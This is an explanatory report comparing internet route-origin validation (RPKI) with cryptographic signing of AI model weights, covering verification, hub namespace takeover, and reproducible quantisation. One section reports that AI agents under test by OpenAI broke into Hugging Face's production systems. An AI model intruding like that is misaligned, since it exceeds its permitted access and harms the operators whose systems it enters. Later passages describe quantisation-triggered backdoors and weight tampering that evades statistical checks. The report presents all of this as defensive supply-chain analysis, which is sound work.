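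If a network filters invalid routes but its provider does not, the network has a better case for saying that it lost something. It still cannot be sure where its packets go, and its filter may hide a hijack that it would otherwise have seen. It can also lose contact with a destination when its provider prefers an invalid route. None of this makes it easier for a hijacker to capture the network's traffic, but an operator who filters should not take a clean routing table as proof that nothing is wrong.

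Other networks' filters protect networks that do no filtering, which gives them less reason to install their own. Hlavacek and colleagues note that networks at the edge earn nothing from carrying other networks' traffic and so have no business reason to filter, while a provider loses paid traffic in a hijack. Protection from others' filters therefore helps keep deployment partial, which keeps stealthy hijacks possible.

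Ending that state may not require tens of thousands of small networks to cooperate. In Chen and colleagues' model, 8,323 networks could divert other networks' traffic without the victims' knowledge, but just 245 of them account for 80 per cent of these stealthy hijacks. If those 245 filtered out invalid routes, most of that hidden risk would probably disappear. Angola Cables needed only about a week to remove most of the invalid routes from its own network.

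## How AI model weights are signed and verified

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) ties a folder of model files to whoever signed them, much as a ROA ties a block of addresses to the network that may announce it. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software on 4 April 2025, and the written specification followed in June. In the OpenSSF podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), project lead Mihai Maruseac gave two reasons for a separate specification. The April release had changed a test format that some early adopters were already using, which caused compatibility problems. The software was also written in Python, and a specification lets others write compatible tools in languages such as Go or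 Rust.

### From a folder of files to one signature file

The software signs a model in five steps:

1. It hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process).
2. It writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of each file.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software. The statement has room for further information about the model.
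4. It signs the statement and wraps statement and signature together in an "envelope".
5. It adds whatever a checker needs to test the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one file, by default called model.sig, which the developer publishes beside the model.

Signing does not change the model files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that putting the signature inside the model would require adapting an ever-growing number of file formats.

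Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why developers sign a manifest, a list of the model's files. If they signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine files that do not belong together, and every signature would still be valid. If they signed the whole model as one block, a user who needed only some of the files would have to download and check all of them. With a manifest, users can check only the files they need, which helps when a hub offers the same model in several formats.

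### Plain keys, certificates and login identities

OMS leaves the choice of key to the developer, who has three main options:

- **A plain key pair.** The user needs the developer's public key and has to get it from a reliable source.
- **A certificate.** A company can use one from a certificate authority, in which case the user follows the chain up to a trust anchor, or write its own, which the user must then trust directly.
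- **Sigstore.** The developer signs with an ordinary login and keeps no long-term key.

OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a free public signing service for software, because developers then have no key to guard or revoke. It supports the other methods for organisations that already have their own signing systems. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure for models:

1. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated training pipeline can use an identity of its own instead.
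2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that login. It is valid only long enough to sign one model.
3. The software signs the manifest with the matching private key, which nobody needs afterwards.
4. It enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to remove old ones. The log returns proof of the entry, and the software stores this in the signature file.

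A user can check the model years after the signing certificate expired, because the log entry shows when the model was signed. The log also helps developers detect misuse, such as an employee secretly signing a model in the company's name, but only if someone checks it. Sigstore's documentation for the library, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), therefore tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

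Short-lived certificates limit the damage from a theft only if they really expire. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access. Sigstore users depend on its software and the login provider, much as networks using RPKI depend on the registries.

### One changed byte, then a missing signature

Suppose a developer signs a three-file model through Sigstore as release@example.org, and an attacker then changes one byte of the weights on the hub. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

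| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 4be1… | 4be1… |
| tokenizer.json | 90c7… | 90c7… |
| model.safetensors | d25a… | 7f13… |

The user runs the verification command and names release@example.org as the expected signer. The software first checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature on the manifest, and all three pass because the attacker has not touched model.sig. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. The third hash differs, so verification fails. In a similar test, Red Hat deleted an IBM model's configuration file after signing, and the software reported a signature mismatch.

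The attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match it. The attacker could also sign a new manifest with another account. That signature would be valid, but the check would fail because the signer's identity wouldn't match the one the user specified.

Deleting model.sig is easier. The verification command then has no signature to check, so the outcome depends on the user's rule for unsigned models.

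| The user's rule | Altered model with the old signature | Altered model without a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | loads | loads |
| Check the signature if there is one | rejected | loads |
| Require the developer's signature | rejected | rejected |

Rejecting models with invalid signatures but accepting unsigned ones stops only careless attackers, because an attacker who can change the weights on a hub can usually delete the signature too. Origin validation also fails open, but it is stronger because networks fetch ROAs from repositories that a hijacker does not control, so the hijacker cannot delete the victim's ROA. A model's signature normally comes from the same place as the model, so whoever supplies a false model can also withhold the evidence against it. Requiring a valid signature works, but the user has to know that the developer signs its models.

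The verification software can also be wrong or too lenient. Sigstore's *Releases* records that version 1.0.1 fixed a bug that made the command-line tool report success even when verification failed. An automated pipeline that relied on that result would have accepted altered models. Version 1.1.0 added an option to ignore files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. This helps users who keep notes or caches there, but it would also let through a malicious script added to a genuine model.

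### What the user has to know in advance

Signing works with default settings, but verification requires the user to specify the expected signer. According to Sigstore's documentation, no sensible default exists because the software has no way to determine whose signature the user wants. For a signature made with a plain key or certificate, the user supplies the key or the certificate chain. For a Sigstore signature, the user supplies the signer's identity and the login provider that confirmed it.

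*Signature verification*, IBM's instructions for its Granite models, identifies the signer by the email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service. Both are necessary because another login provider might let someone else register the same address. The software can then establish that this account signed the files, but not that the account is entitled to publish models called Granite. In RPKI, the registries establish the equivalent entitlement for IP addresses.

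As with a posted hash, the user has to get the identity from a source an attacker does not control, which rules out the model's download page. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the company's certificate from NGC, the catalogue that also supplies the models and signatures. This protects against changes made after the download or on another website. But an attacker who controlled NGC could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and a new user would not notice.

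CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor is true only for users who get the right key or identity from a source other than the distributor and reject unsigned models.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days* that a stored hash can show that a file has not changed, but not that it was the right file to begin with. A signature adds someone who vouches for the file, but CoSAI writes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and leaves testing to the producer.

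The same applies to the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, abilities and limits. If the card is one of the files in the folder, the signature shows that nobody has edited it since. It does not show that the card is true. CoSAI recommends treating every signed statement as a claim by a particular party, in one of three forms:

- an integrity claim, that a model has a certain hash
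- a provenance claim, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs
- a property claim, for example that it reached a certain score on a test.

The user decides whether to trust the signer, then checks the signature before relying on the content. If a claim turns out to be false, the signature shows who made it, and users can stop trusting that signer. This helps after an incident but does not warn the first victims.

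NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so its signature does not reveal earlier tampering. Maruseac mentions a case in which an intern sabotaged colleagues' training by corrupting a checkpoint from which the job later restarted. A signature on the finished model would not have revealed the damage, but a signature on each checkpoint would have, provided that the training job checked it before restarting. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training produces the files, and again at publication.

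### Hashing files of many gigabytes

Checking a model takes much more work than checking a route. The computer has to read and hash every byte of the files it will use, and OpenSSF advises doing so each time the model is used. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that occupied 8.6 gigabytes in their tests, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At that speed, hashing a 100-gigabyte model would take about five minutes.

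The delay arises partly because each step of a standard hash function needs the result of the one before, so extra processor cores do not help with a single file. The signing software can divide a large file into pieces, called shards, and record a hash for each, so it can hash several at once. Sentry divides the model much more finely, into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and uses the thousands of parallel units in a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. It hashes all the blocks, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree.

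Gan and Ghodsi compared the fastest version of this method with one-stream hashing on a 64-core processor. Their GPU was an NVIDIA RTX A6000.

| Model | Hash function | Speed-up on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2 (1.1 GB) | SHA-256 | 11 times |
| GPT2-XL (8.6 GB) | SHA3 | 269 times |

The gain was smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. On an A100, a GPU built for data centres, SHA-256 hashing of GPT2-XL was 52 times as fast as on the CPU. Hashing many shards at once on the CPU would narrow these gaps. The largest model in the tests was small by current standards. The method needs little extra memory, 54 megabytes for GPT2-XL.

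Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar system for Intel's GPUs. They write that a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes to check on a processor and seconds on a GPU. They also estimate that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to check a company's 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each. That works out at 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes per second, so 100 gigabytes would take 36 to 72 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads a model once a day, but it matters more for a service that starts new copies whenever demand rises.

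GPU hashing also improves security. If the CPU checks the model and then copies it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the machine's memory could alter the weights between the two steps. Hashing the weights after they reach GPU memory prevents this, but only if the attacker doesn't control the software that does the checking. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's own system is secure.

Neither method is yet a routine part of model signing. According to *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), a progress report by OpenSSF's working group, Intel and Purdue University, where Gan and Ghodsi work, have started a joint group on GPU-based checks. The code in OpenSSF's shared hashing library, *gpu-hashlib*, is complete for Intel's GPUs but only a placeholder for NVIDIA's. Maruseac suggests that some users can do less work by verifying a model once after downloading it and then keeping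 it in storage that nobody can change.

### Who signs models

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company began signing models in March 2025. It has since signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, which marks them with a "Signed" badge. For a model such as Meta's Llama 3.1, the signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but users have to trust NVIDIA's handling of the model between Meta and NGC.

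Checking a signature is less automatic than signing. NVIDIA's packaged software for running models automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads. To check the signature, the user has to find out which version the package uses, download the model, signature and certificate, and run a separate command.

IBM began signing with Granite 4.0 in October 2025. According to Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, IBM says these were the world's first models with both signatures and certification under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. IBM still describes signing as experimental in its instructions. The OpenSSF working group also lists Cohere, a Canadian AI company, as an adopter. On Kaggle, according to Maruseac, the upload software creates a signature and the site verifies it, so developers do not have to learn a new tool.

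Programs that load models are further behind. In July 2026 Maruseac described automatic checks in frameworks such as PyTorch as a future possibility. He also asked for volunteers to add verification to tools like Ollama, which download a model in the background the first time somebody uses it. Automatic checks would protect users who would never run a verification command, much as a large carrier's filter protects customers who have never heard of RPKI.

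### Levels of signing and the next version

CoSAI proposes three maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing.

| Level | What the developer signs | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | the model's files | who signed them and whether they have changed |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | also the links to earlier models and other components | which models this one came from |
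| 3. Structured attestations and policy | also detailed records of training, properties and compliance | whether the model meets the user's own rules, for example on training data |

The current software mainly supports the first level. Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, was still the latest in July 2026, when Maruseac said 1.2 would come soon. The package is labelled "alpha", although its developers have promised a stable interface since 1.0.

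CoSAI expects organisations at different levels to exchange models for some time. A company that keeps full records will receive models from partners that have only a basic signature or gaps in their history, and CoSAI advises it to fall back on whatever it can still verify. This is practical, but it is a form of failing open, since an attacker may be able to remove the more detailed records and pass the model off as one from a less advanced partner.

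Version 2 is meant to support the higher levels. At present, each signature file can hold only one kind of statement, so a model with a long history could come with dozens of files. The developers want to combine them in a single file, and one proposal puts each signed statement on its own line. Maruseac acknowledged that somebody could then delete a line. On the project's issue tracker, a contributor called ralphbean asked whether the model's signature should include the hashes of the other statements. If it did, a user could see that one was missing, as a validator can with the files on an RPKI manifest. The user would still have to require the model's signature.

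## Who may publish under a name: address registries, identity providers and model hubs

The holder of a name, such as the address block 10.20.0.0/16, uses a ROA to declare which network may announce it. The declaration applies to every announcement of that block, whoever sends it. An OMS signature on a model's files shows that the owner of a certain key or login signed exactly those bytes, but it does not establish who may publish a model called Granite or Llama.

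| | ROA | OMS model signature |
|---|---|---|
| What it connects | a block of addresses and a network | a set of files and a signer |
| Who confirms that the signer is entitled to the name | the registry that allocated the block | nobody |
| Where users get it | repositories separate from BGP | normally the same page as the model |
| A false item with no signature of its own | invalid, if the holder has signed a ROA | merely unsigned |
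| Genuine content that somebody has altered | no check | verification fails |

If AS 64666 hijacks an address block, the victim's Route Origin Authorization (ROA) lets other networks detect the false route, but an unsigned copy of a Granite model doesn't conflict with any record. A developer can publish a rule that all its models must be signed, but no independent body decides who may set that rule for a given name.

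A model signature has the advantage that it can travel with the files, so a company that receives a model on a disk from a supplier can check it without trusting the supplier. A ROA cannot be used to check the data that arrives over an authorised route.

### Why registries can vouch for addresses

The Internet works only if no two organisations use the same public addresses for different purposes, and IPv4 has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Someone therefore had to allocate blocks and record their holders long before anyone proposed signing those records. A registry that certifies a block is confirming its own earlier decision, so it needs no outside evidence of who is entitled to the block.

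Model names are not scarce, and no central body allocates them. Two companies can each release a model called Atlas without any technical conflict, and many derived models legitimately include the name of their base model. A body that certified model names would have to decide who has the better claim to a name. Address registries avoided this kind of dispute by leaving organisations' names out of RPKI certificates.

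Deployers rely on substitutes, most often the hub account. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and a model name. Each account name is unique on the site, but people can still register somebody else's name first. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes malicious accounts whose names resemble or exactly match those of known organisations.

The site also puts a "Verified" badge on individual changes to a repository. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that git, the underlying version-control system, checks who may upload a change but not who wrote it, so anyone can upload one under another person's name. The badge means that the change has a signature from a key that the author added to their own account. An unsigned change has no signing status. The badge connects a change to an account, but visitors still have to work out whether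 the account belongs to the company whose name it uses.

Web domains and login providers have similar limits. A domain certificate shows that whoever requested it controlled the domain or, as in the hijack of Softaculous, the route to the domain when the certificate was issued. Google can confirm that somebody logged in as release@example.org, but it has no information about which models that person may publish.

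### Abandoned names on Hugging Face

A model hub comes closest to being a registry, because it hands out names and lets only the account holder publish under them. But in *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name. They illustrate the danger with an invented company, DentalAI, and its model toothfAIry.

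In the simpler case, DentalAI deletes its account. Programs that request "DentalAI/toothfAIry" get an error until an attacker registers the name and uploads a different model under the same path. The programs then load the attacker's model without an error.

In the other case, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the models to its own account and deletes DentalAI's. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so users have no reason to change their programs. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model, with no interruption that might warn anyone.

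Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that run models from Hugging Face. Both still offered several models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that gave them access to the machine running it. The code worked on both, though on Vertex AI it gave access only to a container with limited permissions. They removed the code after these demonstrations. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names, and several vulnerable models on Kaggle.

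After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. For everyone else, they recommend pinning, in which a program requests one exact version by its identifier instead of the latest version under a name. A stranger who takes over the name cannot supply that version. Pinning ties the program to particular files, so the user has to pick the right version only once.

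Signatures would also have exposed the swap, but only to users who required DentalAI's original key or login. Users who relied on the "Verified" badge could still be fooled, because the new owner of the name can add a key too.

A certificate system like RPKI would not by itself protect users when a name passes to a new holder, since it would certify whoever holds the name now. Address blocks change hands in the same way, and a program that still uses an old address may reach a stranger. Registries have to reissue addresses because addresses are scarce, but a hub could retire every name that anyone has used and lose almost nothing.

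### The takeover of Orange España's registry account

A registry knows which company holds an address block, but it takes instructions from whoever logs in to that company's account. Madory, in *Digging into the Orange España Hack*, used archived RPKI data to reconstruct what the intruder with the password "ripeadmin" did on 3 January 2024 (times are UTC):

- At 09:28 somebody starts to create and delete ROAs. At 09:42 a new ROA for 149.74.0.0/16 has a maximum length of 16, which makes Orange's own smaller blocks inside it invalid. Within minutes the intruder signs ROAs for nearly all of those blocks too, and they become valid again.
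- At about the same time, the intruder signs ROAs that authorise an unrelated network, AS 49581, for four of Orange's blocks. The one for 149.74.0.0/16 has no effect, because that block already has a correct ROA. Two other blocks are invalid only briefly, until the intruder signs correct ROAs for them. The routes in 62.36.0.0/16 stay invalid.
- At about 14:20 the intruder does the same to two much larger blocks, 85.48.0.0/12 and 90.160.0.0/12, which together contain about 2.1 million addresses. More than a thousand of Orange's routes become invalid. The number of its routes in the global table falls from about 9,200 to 7,400, and its incoming traffic collapses.
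- Shortly before 18:00 Orange's engineers, back in control of the account, sign correct ROAs.

Cartwright-Cox (2024) notes in *Signed but not secure* that the account had no two-factor login and that most connections returned at about 19:00.

Apparently nobody had used the account to create a ROA before that day, so RPKI cut off a company that had not been using it. An address holder that signs nothing is still exposed to anyone who can sign in its name. Filtering increased the damage the stolen password could do. In 2016, when hardly any large provider dropped invalid routes, the same false ROAs would have had little effect. Madory argues that RPKI was no more the cause than a router would be if somebody stole its password, which is fair as to blame.

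The hurried repair left more than a thousand smaller routes invalid because the new ROAs for the two /12 blocks had a maximum length of 12, although traffic still arrived over the /12s. On 8 January Orange raised the limit to 24, which made the smaller routes valid. But the two blocks contain 8,192 possible /24s, far more than Orange seems to have been announcing there, and the unannounced ones became open to forged-origin hijacks.

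A thief with a developer's Sigstore login could sign a malicious model in the developer's name, much as Orange's intruder could have authorised a network of their own. But the thief could not make the developer's genuine models fail verification, because a signature on one set of files does not affect any other. An intruder can do that kind of damage with ROAs, because authorising one network makes routes from every unlisted network invalid. If a registry of model names worked the same way, users could recognise unsigned fakes, but anyone who broke into a developer's registry account could also make the developer's real models look fake.

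### Validators that disagree or crash

Networks that check routes also depend on their validator software. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the three main programs with about 20 million generated records and found 61 ways in which the programs treated the same record differently. They traced 23 of these to flaws in the roughly 50 standards that define RPKI, and attributed the other 38 to software that did not follow clear rules.

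In the most serious case, Amazon's certificates contained an organisation name, and the standards are unclear on whether that is allowed. FORT's developers decided that it was not, so networks using FORT treated more than 6,000 Amazon prefixes as if they had no ROAs. Nobody lost a connection, which made the problem easy to overlook. Amazon's prefixes are no longer affected, but the standards are still unclear, and rpki-client now rejects such certificates too.

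The day-to-day effect of such differences is small. When Jacobsen and colleagues ran the three programs side by side on 5 January 2025, most differences disappeared once each program had fetched the latest data. The two that persisted affected at most 16 triples in total. Jacobsen and colleagues worry that a holder could trigger one of the other differences through a harmless change to its records without ever finding out.

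They also found two bugs that let a malformed record crash a validator, one in FORT and one in Routinator. A crash matters more if the network has no other validator. Chung found in *RoVista+* that only 14 per cent of the networks that filter for themselves use several validators in different networks, while just over half depend on a single one. Because validation fails open, an operator whose only validator has stopped may see no sign of it in the traffic.

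### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's production systems and remained active there for about two and a half days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and confirmed that its published software packages were clean.

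Later findings showed that the agents had reached further. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they got into production clusters, an internal database, a few source-control repositories and a store of 136 keys. They also gained write access, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised code changes and no altered packages that had shipped.

These findings are reassuring about the models, but they come from Hugging Face's examination of its own systems. A deployer with a signed model and the developer's key from another source could have checked the files independently. A deployer with an unsigned model had to trust Hugging Face's findings unless they had kept an earlier copy or its hash.

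A model hub both decides who holds a name and delivers the files, two jobs that routing keeps separate. An intruder in control of an address registry could sign false ROAs, but would still have to announce a route to gain any traffic, and other networks could see the announcement. An intruder in full control of a hub could replace a model's files without announcing anything.

### How quickly an error can be undone

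Validators keep fetching the current records, so a holder can correct a bad ROA everywhere without contacting any network. Männel, de Kock and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Propagation Time of RPKI Validity Changes on the Dataplane*, measured how long this takes. From November 2025 to January 2026 they watched RIPE NCC's repository with a fast validator of their own. Whenever a ROA changed, they traced the path to the affected prefix from more than 300 places, every three minutes for an hour. Of the 24,886 changes they saw, 1,493 made a prefix invalid or stopped it from being invalid.

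| Change | Prefix's network has one provider | Prefix's network has several providers |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid to valid or not found, until half the places could reach the prefix | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Valid or not found to invalid, until half the places had lost it | 30 minutes | 42 minutes |

The figures are medians. Restoring a route is probably faster than removing one because a single working path is enough to restore it, whereas a route disappears only when every path to it has closed. That would also explain why having several providers speeds up restoration and slows down removal.

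Repairing a mistaken ROA is therefore fairly quick, but signing a first ROA during a hijack is a slow defence. Männel and colleagues note that a 2018 hijack of Amazon's domain-name service lasted almost two hours, and they advise holders to sign in advance. They also recommend that validators fetch new data at least every ten minutes. Chung's longer estimate is one to two hours, including about 37 minutes between the validator and the router. Müller-Brus and colleagues found that 40 of the 90 repositories they could reach publish ROAs for the addresses of their own servers, and a mistake in one of those ROAs could cut off the server that has to distribute the correction.

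Model signing has no comparable way to withdraw a statement, because the verification command does not check whether the developer still endorses the model. A developer who discovers that a signed model is dangerous can remove it from the hub and warn people, but every existing copy will still pass verification. Google's daily scan of its catalogue is closer to what validators do, but it covers only that catalogue and takes up to a day to react, where validators take minutes. On the other hand, a registry's mistake cannot suddenly disable a model that somebody is already running.

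### Changing the signature algorithm

On 5 December 2026 two AI companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. The weaknesses are mathematical, so the only full remedy is to replace the affected algorithms. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward the switch of their own systems to these standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

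It is unclear from the announcement whether RPKI or model signing is affected, but it makes the speed of a change more important. *PQC for RPKI* (Yoshikawa, 2026) reports that RPKI currently accepts only one combination for production use, RSA-2048 signatures with SHA-256 hashes. Doesburg, writing on RIPE's research site, rates RSA-2048 at 112 bits of security against ordinary computers, meaning the best attack takes about 2^112 steps. NIST's lowest security level for post-quantum algorithms corresponds to 128 bits.

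Each RPKI record states which algorithm it uses, but the IETF, which writes Internet standards, warned in its migration procedure that experience had shown this to be insufficient. The protocols, software and operators' routines must also be ready for the change. *PQC for the RPKI* calls that procedure impractical. It proposes a "mixed tree", in which each certificate holder switches separately through an ordinary key replacement, without worldwide deadlines or waiting for the registries at the top. *Post-Quantum Signature Experiments and Migration Considerations for the Resource Public Key Infrastructure* (Yoshikawa and Velvindron, 2026) compares the mixed tree with parallel publication, in which old and new records coexist.

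Size is a further obstacle, because post-quantum keys and signatures are usually larger and every validator downloads every record. *PQC for the RPKI* proposes removing an unnecessary signature and public key from each record. This would cut the median ROA from 4,354 to 2,295 bytes with a combination of RSA-2048 and the post-quantum algorithm Falcon-512.

Validators would have to support the new algorithm before holders could rely on it. Jacobsen and colleagues found that rpki-client already accepts elliptic-curve signatures, which the RPKI standards don't yet allow as an alternative to RSA, but Routinator and FORT reject them. A holder that switched to an algorithm a validator doesn't know would lose its protection in networks that use that validator, and its route would become invalid there if its provider still had an RSA-signed ROA for the surrounding block. Such support can take years.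 A 2018 standard introduced a more forgiving way to check certificates, but if RIPE NCC adopted it today, all of its records would become invalid in networks that use rpki-client or FORT.

RPKI's top-level keys are also hard to replace, because every validator stores copies in its configuration. APNIC's *How RFC 9691 improves key rollover in RPKI Trust Anchors* (2025) describes a recent standard meant to make this easier. RPKI may need to change its signature algorithm more than once. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, although the attack affected no production system.

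A model developer can change signature algorithms without waiting for anyone, because the signature is a separate file. The developer signs the unchanged weights again and publishes the new signature, and users need software that can read it. Replacing old signatures is harder. ROAs expire and holders renew them regularly, so records with the old algorithm would disappear within a foreseeable period. Model signatures circulate as long as the files do, and some developers will no longer exist or will not bother to sign old models again.

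If someone learned to forge the old signatures, any program that still accepted them would accept an altered model with a forged signature. Sigstore's log records when a model was signed, but that proof would not help if the log's own signatures used the same weak algorithm. A forged ROA would be harder to use, because the attacker would also have to get it into the data that validators fetch from the repositories. Deployers can prepare by checking the models they depend on now and storing the hashes where nobody can change them. The hashes would still be useful after the signatures could no longer be trusted, unless the weakness were in the hash function itself.

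## Fine-tuned, quantised and hosted models: whether a signature still says what runs

A developer's signature covers exact bytes, so it no longer matches once somebody quantises the model or trains it further. Whoever made the new file can sign it, but that signature identifies only the most recent signer. Route origin validation has a similar gap, because a network that confirms a route's origin still learns little about the path the route took. People who use a model hosted on a company's servers have no file to check.

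### Why two honest quantisers can produce different files

Quantising rounds each weight to a coarser format. In GGUF, the file format of the widely used program llama.cpp, each small block of weights shares a number called the scale, and each weight becomes a small whole number called a code. Multiplying the code by the scale gives back an approximate weight. Dividing a weight of 0.129 by a scale of 0.0200 gives 6.45, which rounds to 6 and comes back as 0.120. With a scale of 0.0198, the same weight gives 6.52, which rounds to 7 and comes back as 0.139.

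The quantising program searches for the scale that gives the smallest overall error. It often uses an importance matrix, a file of statistics from running the model on sample text. A tiny change in the scale can change the stored file.

Liu and Tsai asked whether an outsider could repeat this process and get the same file, bit for bit. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and left out two that contained no GGUF weights. They checked whether each of the other 198 recorded the source weights, the version of the quantising program, any importance matrix, and the program's build environment, such as the compiler and processor type. None recorded all of these.

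The zero was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none named the compiler or the processor. In 148 of the 198 repositories, only the record of version and environment was missing. That count is generous to fine-tuned models, because Liu and Tsai accepted the parent model's weights as the source.

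### Rebuilding eight files

A file may still be possible to rebuild when records are missing. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. The same publisher had produced all four repositories and had also released the full-precision weights and the importance matrices. They tried the rebuilds on x86 and arm64, the two main processor families.

| What the rebuilder used | Files rebuilt exactly on x86 | Files rebuilt exactly on arm64 |
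|---|---|---|
| the information on the model card | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| also the publisher's recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| also the right compiler setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe, which can be read from the finished file, lists the precision of each part of the model. A label such as "Q4_K_M" means the file is mostly 4-bit, but this publisher had kept some parts at higher precision without saying so on the model card.

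The compiler setting controls whether the program may merge a multiplication and an addition into one step. The merged step rounds once instead of twice, so the search sometimes settles on a different scale. The x86 builds did not merge these steps by default, so the setting made no difference there.

Two of the remaining arm64 files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros. The eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release that adapts to the machine it is compiled on. Liu and Tsai never found a matching environment, and their best attempt reproduced 170 of the file's 339 parts.

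The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries matched the published version exactly. The differences were typically about 0.005%, but they changed 141 of the quantised model's 335 parts. An outsider therefore needs the quantiser's own matrix to reproduce the model exactly.

These results show that a few short additions to the record would be enough for an outsider to rebuild recent files of this kind. They come from small models of up to 7 billion weights, mainly from one publisher, so they do not establish how many of the 198 repositories an outsider could rebuild.

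### What a quantiser would have to sign

A quantiser's signature does not link the file to the source weights, so somebody has to quantise the source again and compare the results. Liu and Tsai propose that the quantiser sign a manifest containing:

- a hash of the source weights
- the recipe
- a hash of the importance matrix
- the program version and build environment
- the parts of the model that are not weights, such as the tokenizer and the chat template, which sets the format of conversations.

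Independent rebuilders would repeat the work and publish signed results in a public log, and ordinary users would check the log instead of rebuilding anything themselves. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, has a similar arrangement for software, and independent rebuilds reproduce over 96 per cent of its packages.

The method works best if honest rebuilders always get the same file. In one test, switching off merged arithmetic achieved this for all four formats on both processor families. Model quality barely changed, with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rising from 10.744 to 10.750. But llama.cpp did not switch off merged arithmetic by default, and a proposal to add the option was still open in September 2026.

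A checker could instead tolerate small differences. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF but not adopted by it, proposes something close to this. Whoever quantises the model would sign hashes of the original model, the quantised model and the quantising program, along with the largest error in each layer. Users would reject a model with unusually large errors.

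Liu and Tsai's experiments count against relying on such limits. Ordinary differences between builds typically moved a weight about a twentieth as far as a deliberate change of one code did, so a statistical test could catch tampering that affected 0.2 per cent of the weights. In a model of 1.5 billion weights, about two million scattered changes could still go undetected. They then made small, targeted changes to the numbers that represent a single word, and the model answered "hot" when asked for the opposite of hot. These changes passed all of their statistical tests, though an exact comparison would have caught them.

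Checking a random sample of the file would not be much better. If an attacker changes one block and the checker rebuilds 1 per cent of the blocks, the checker has a 1 per cent chance of catching the change.

Rebuilding also fails if the source weights are malicious. Researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision but misbehave once quantised, and an honest rebuild would reproduce the misbehaving version exactly. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7 per cent for such attacks, but Liu and Tsai could not get published attack code to work on a small model in a preliminary run. The risk is greater because the quantiser usually supplies its own converted copy of the developer's weights. In the one case Liu and Tsai tested, they could reproduce this conversion exactly, so a manifest could in principle link this copy to the files the developer signed.

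### Fine-tuned and merged models

Fine-tuning is much harder for an outsider to repeat than quantising, because it needs the training data and a great deal of computation. Users mostly depend on what the maker declares for fine-tuned models and for merged models, which combine the weights of several models.

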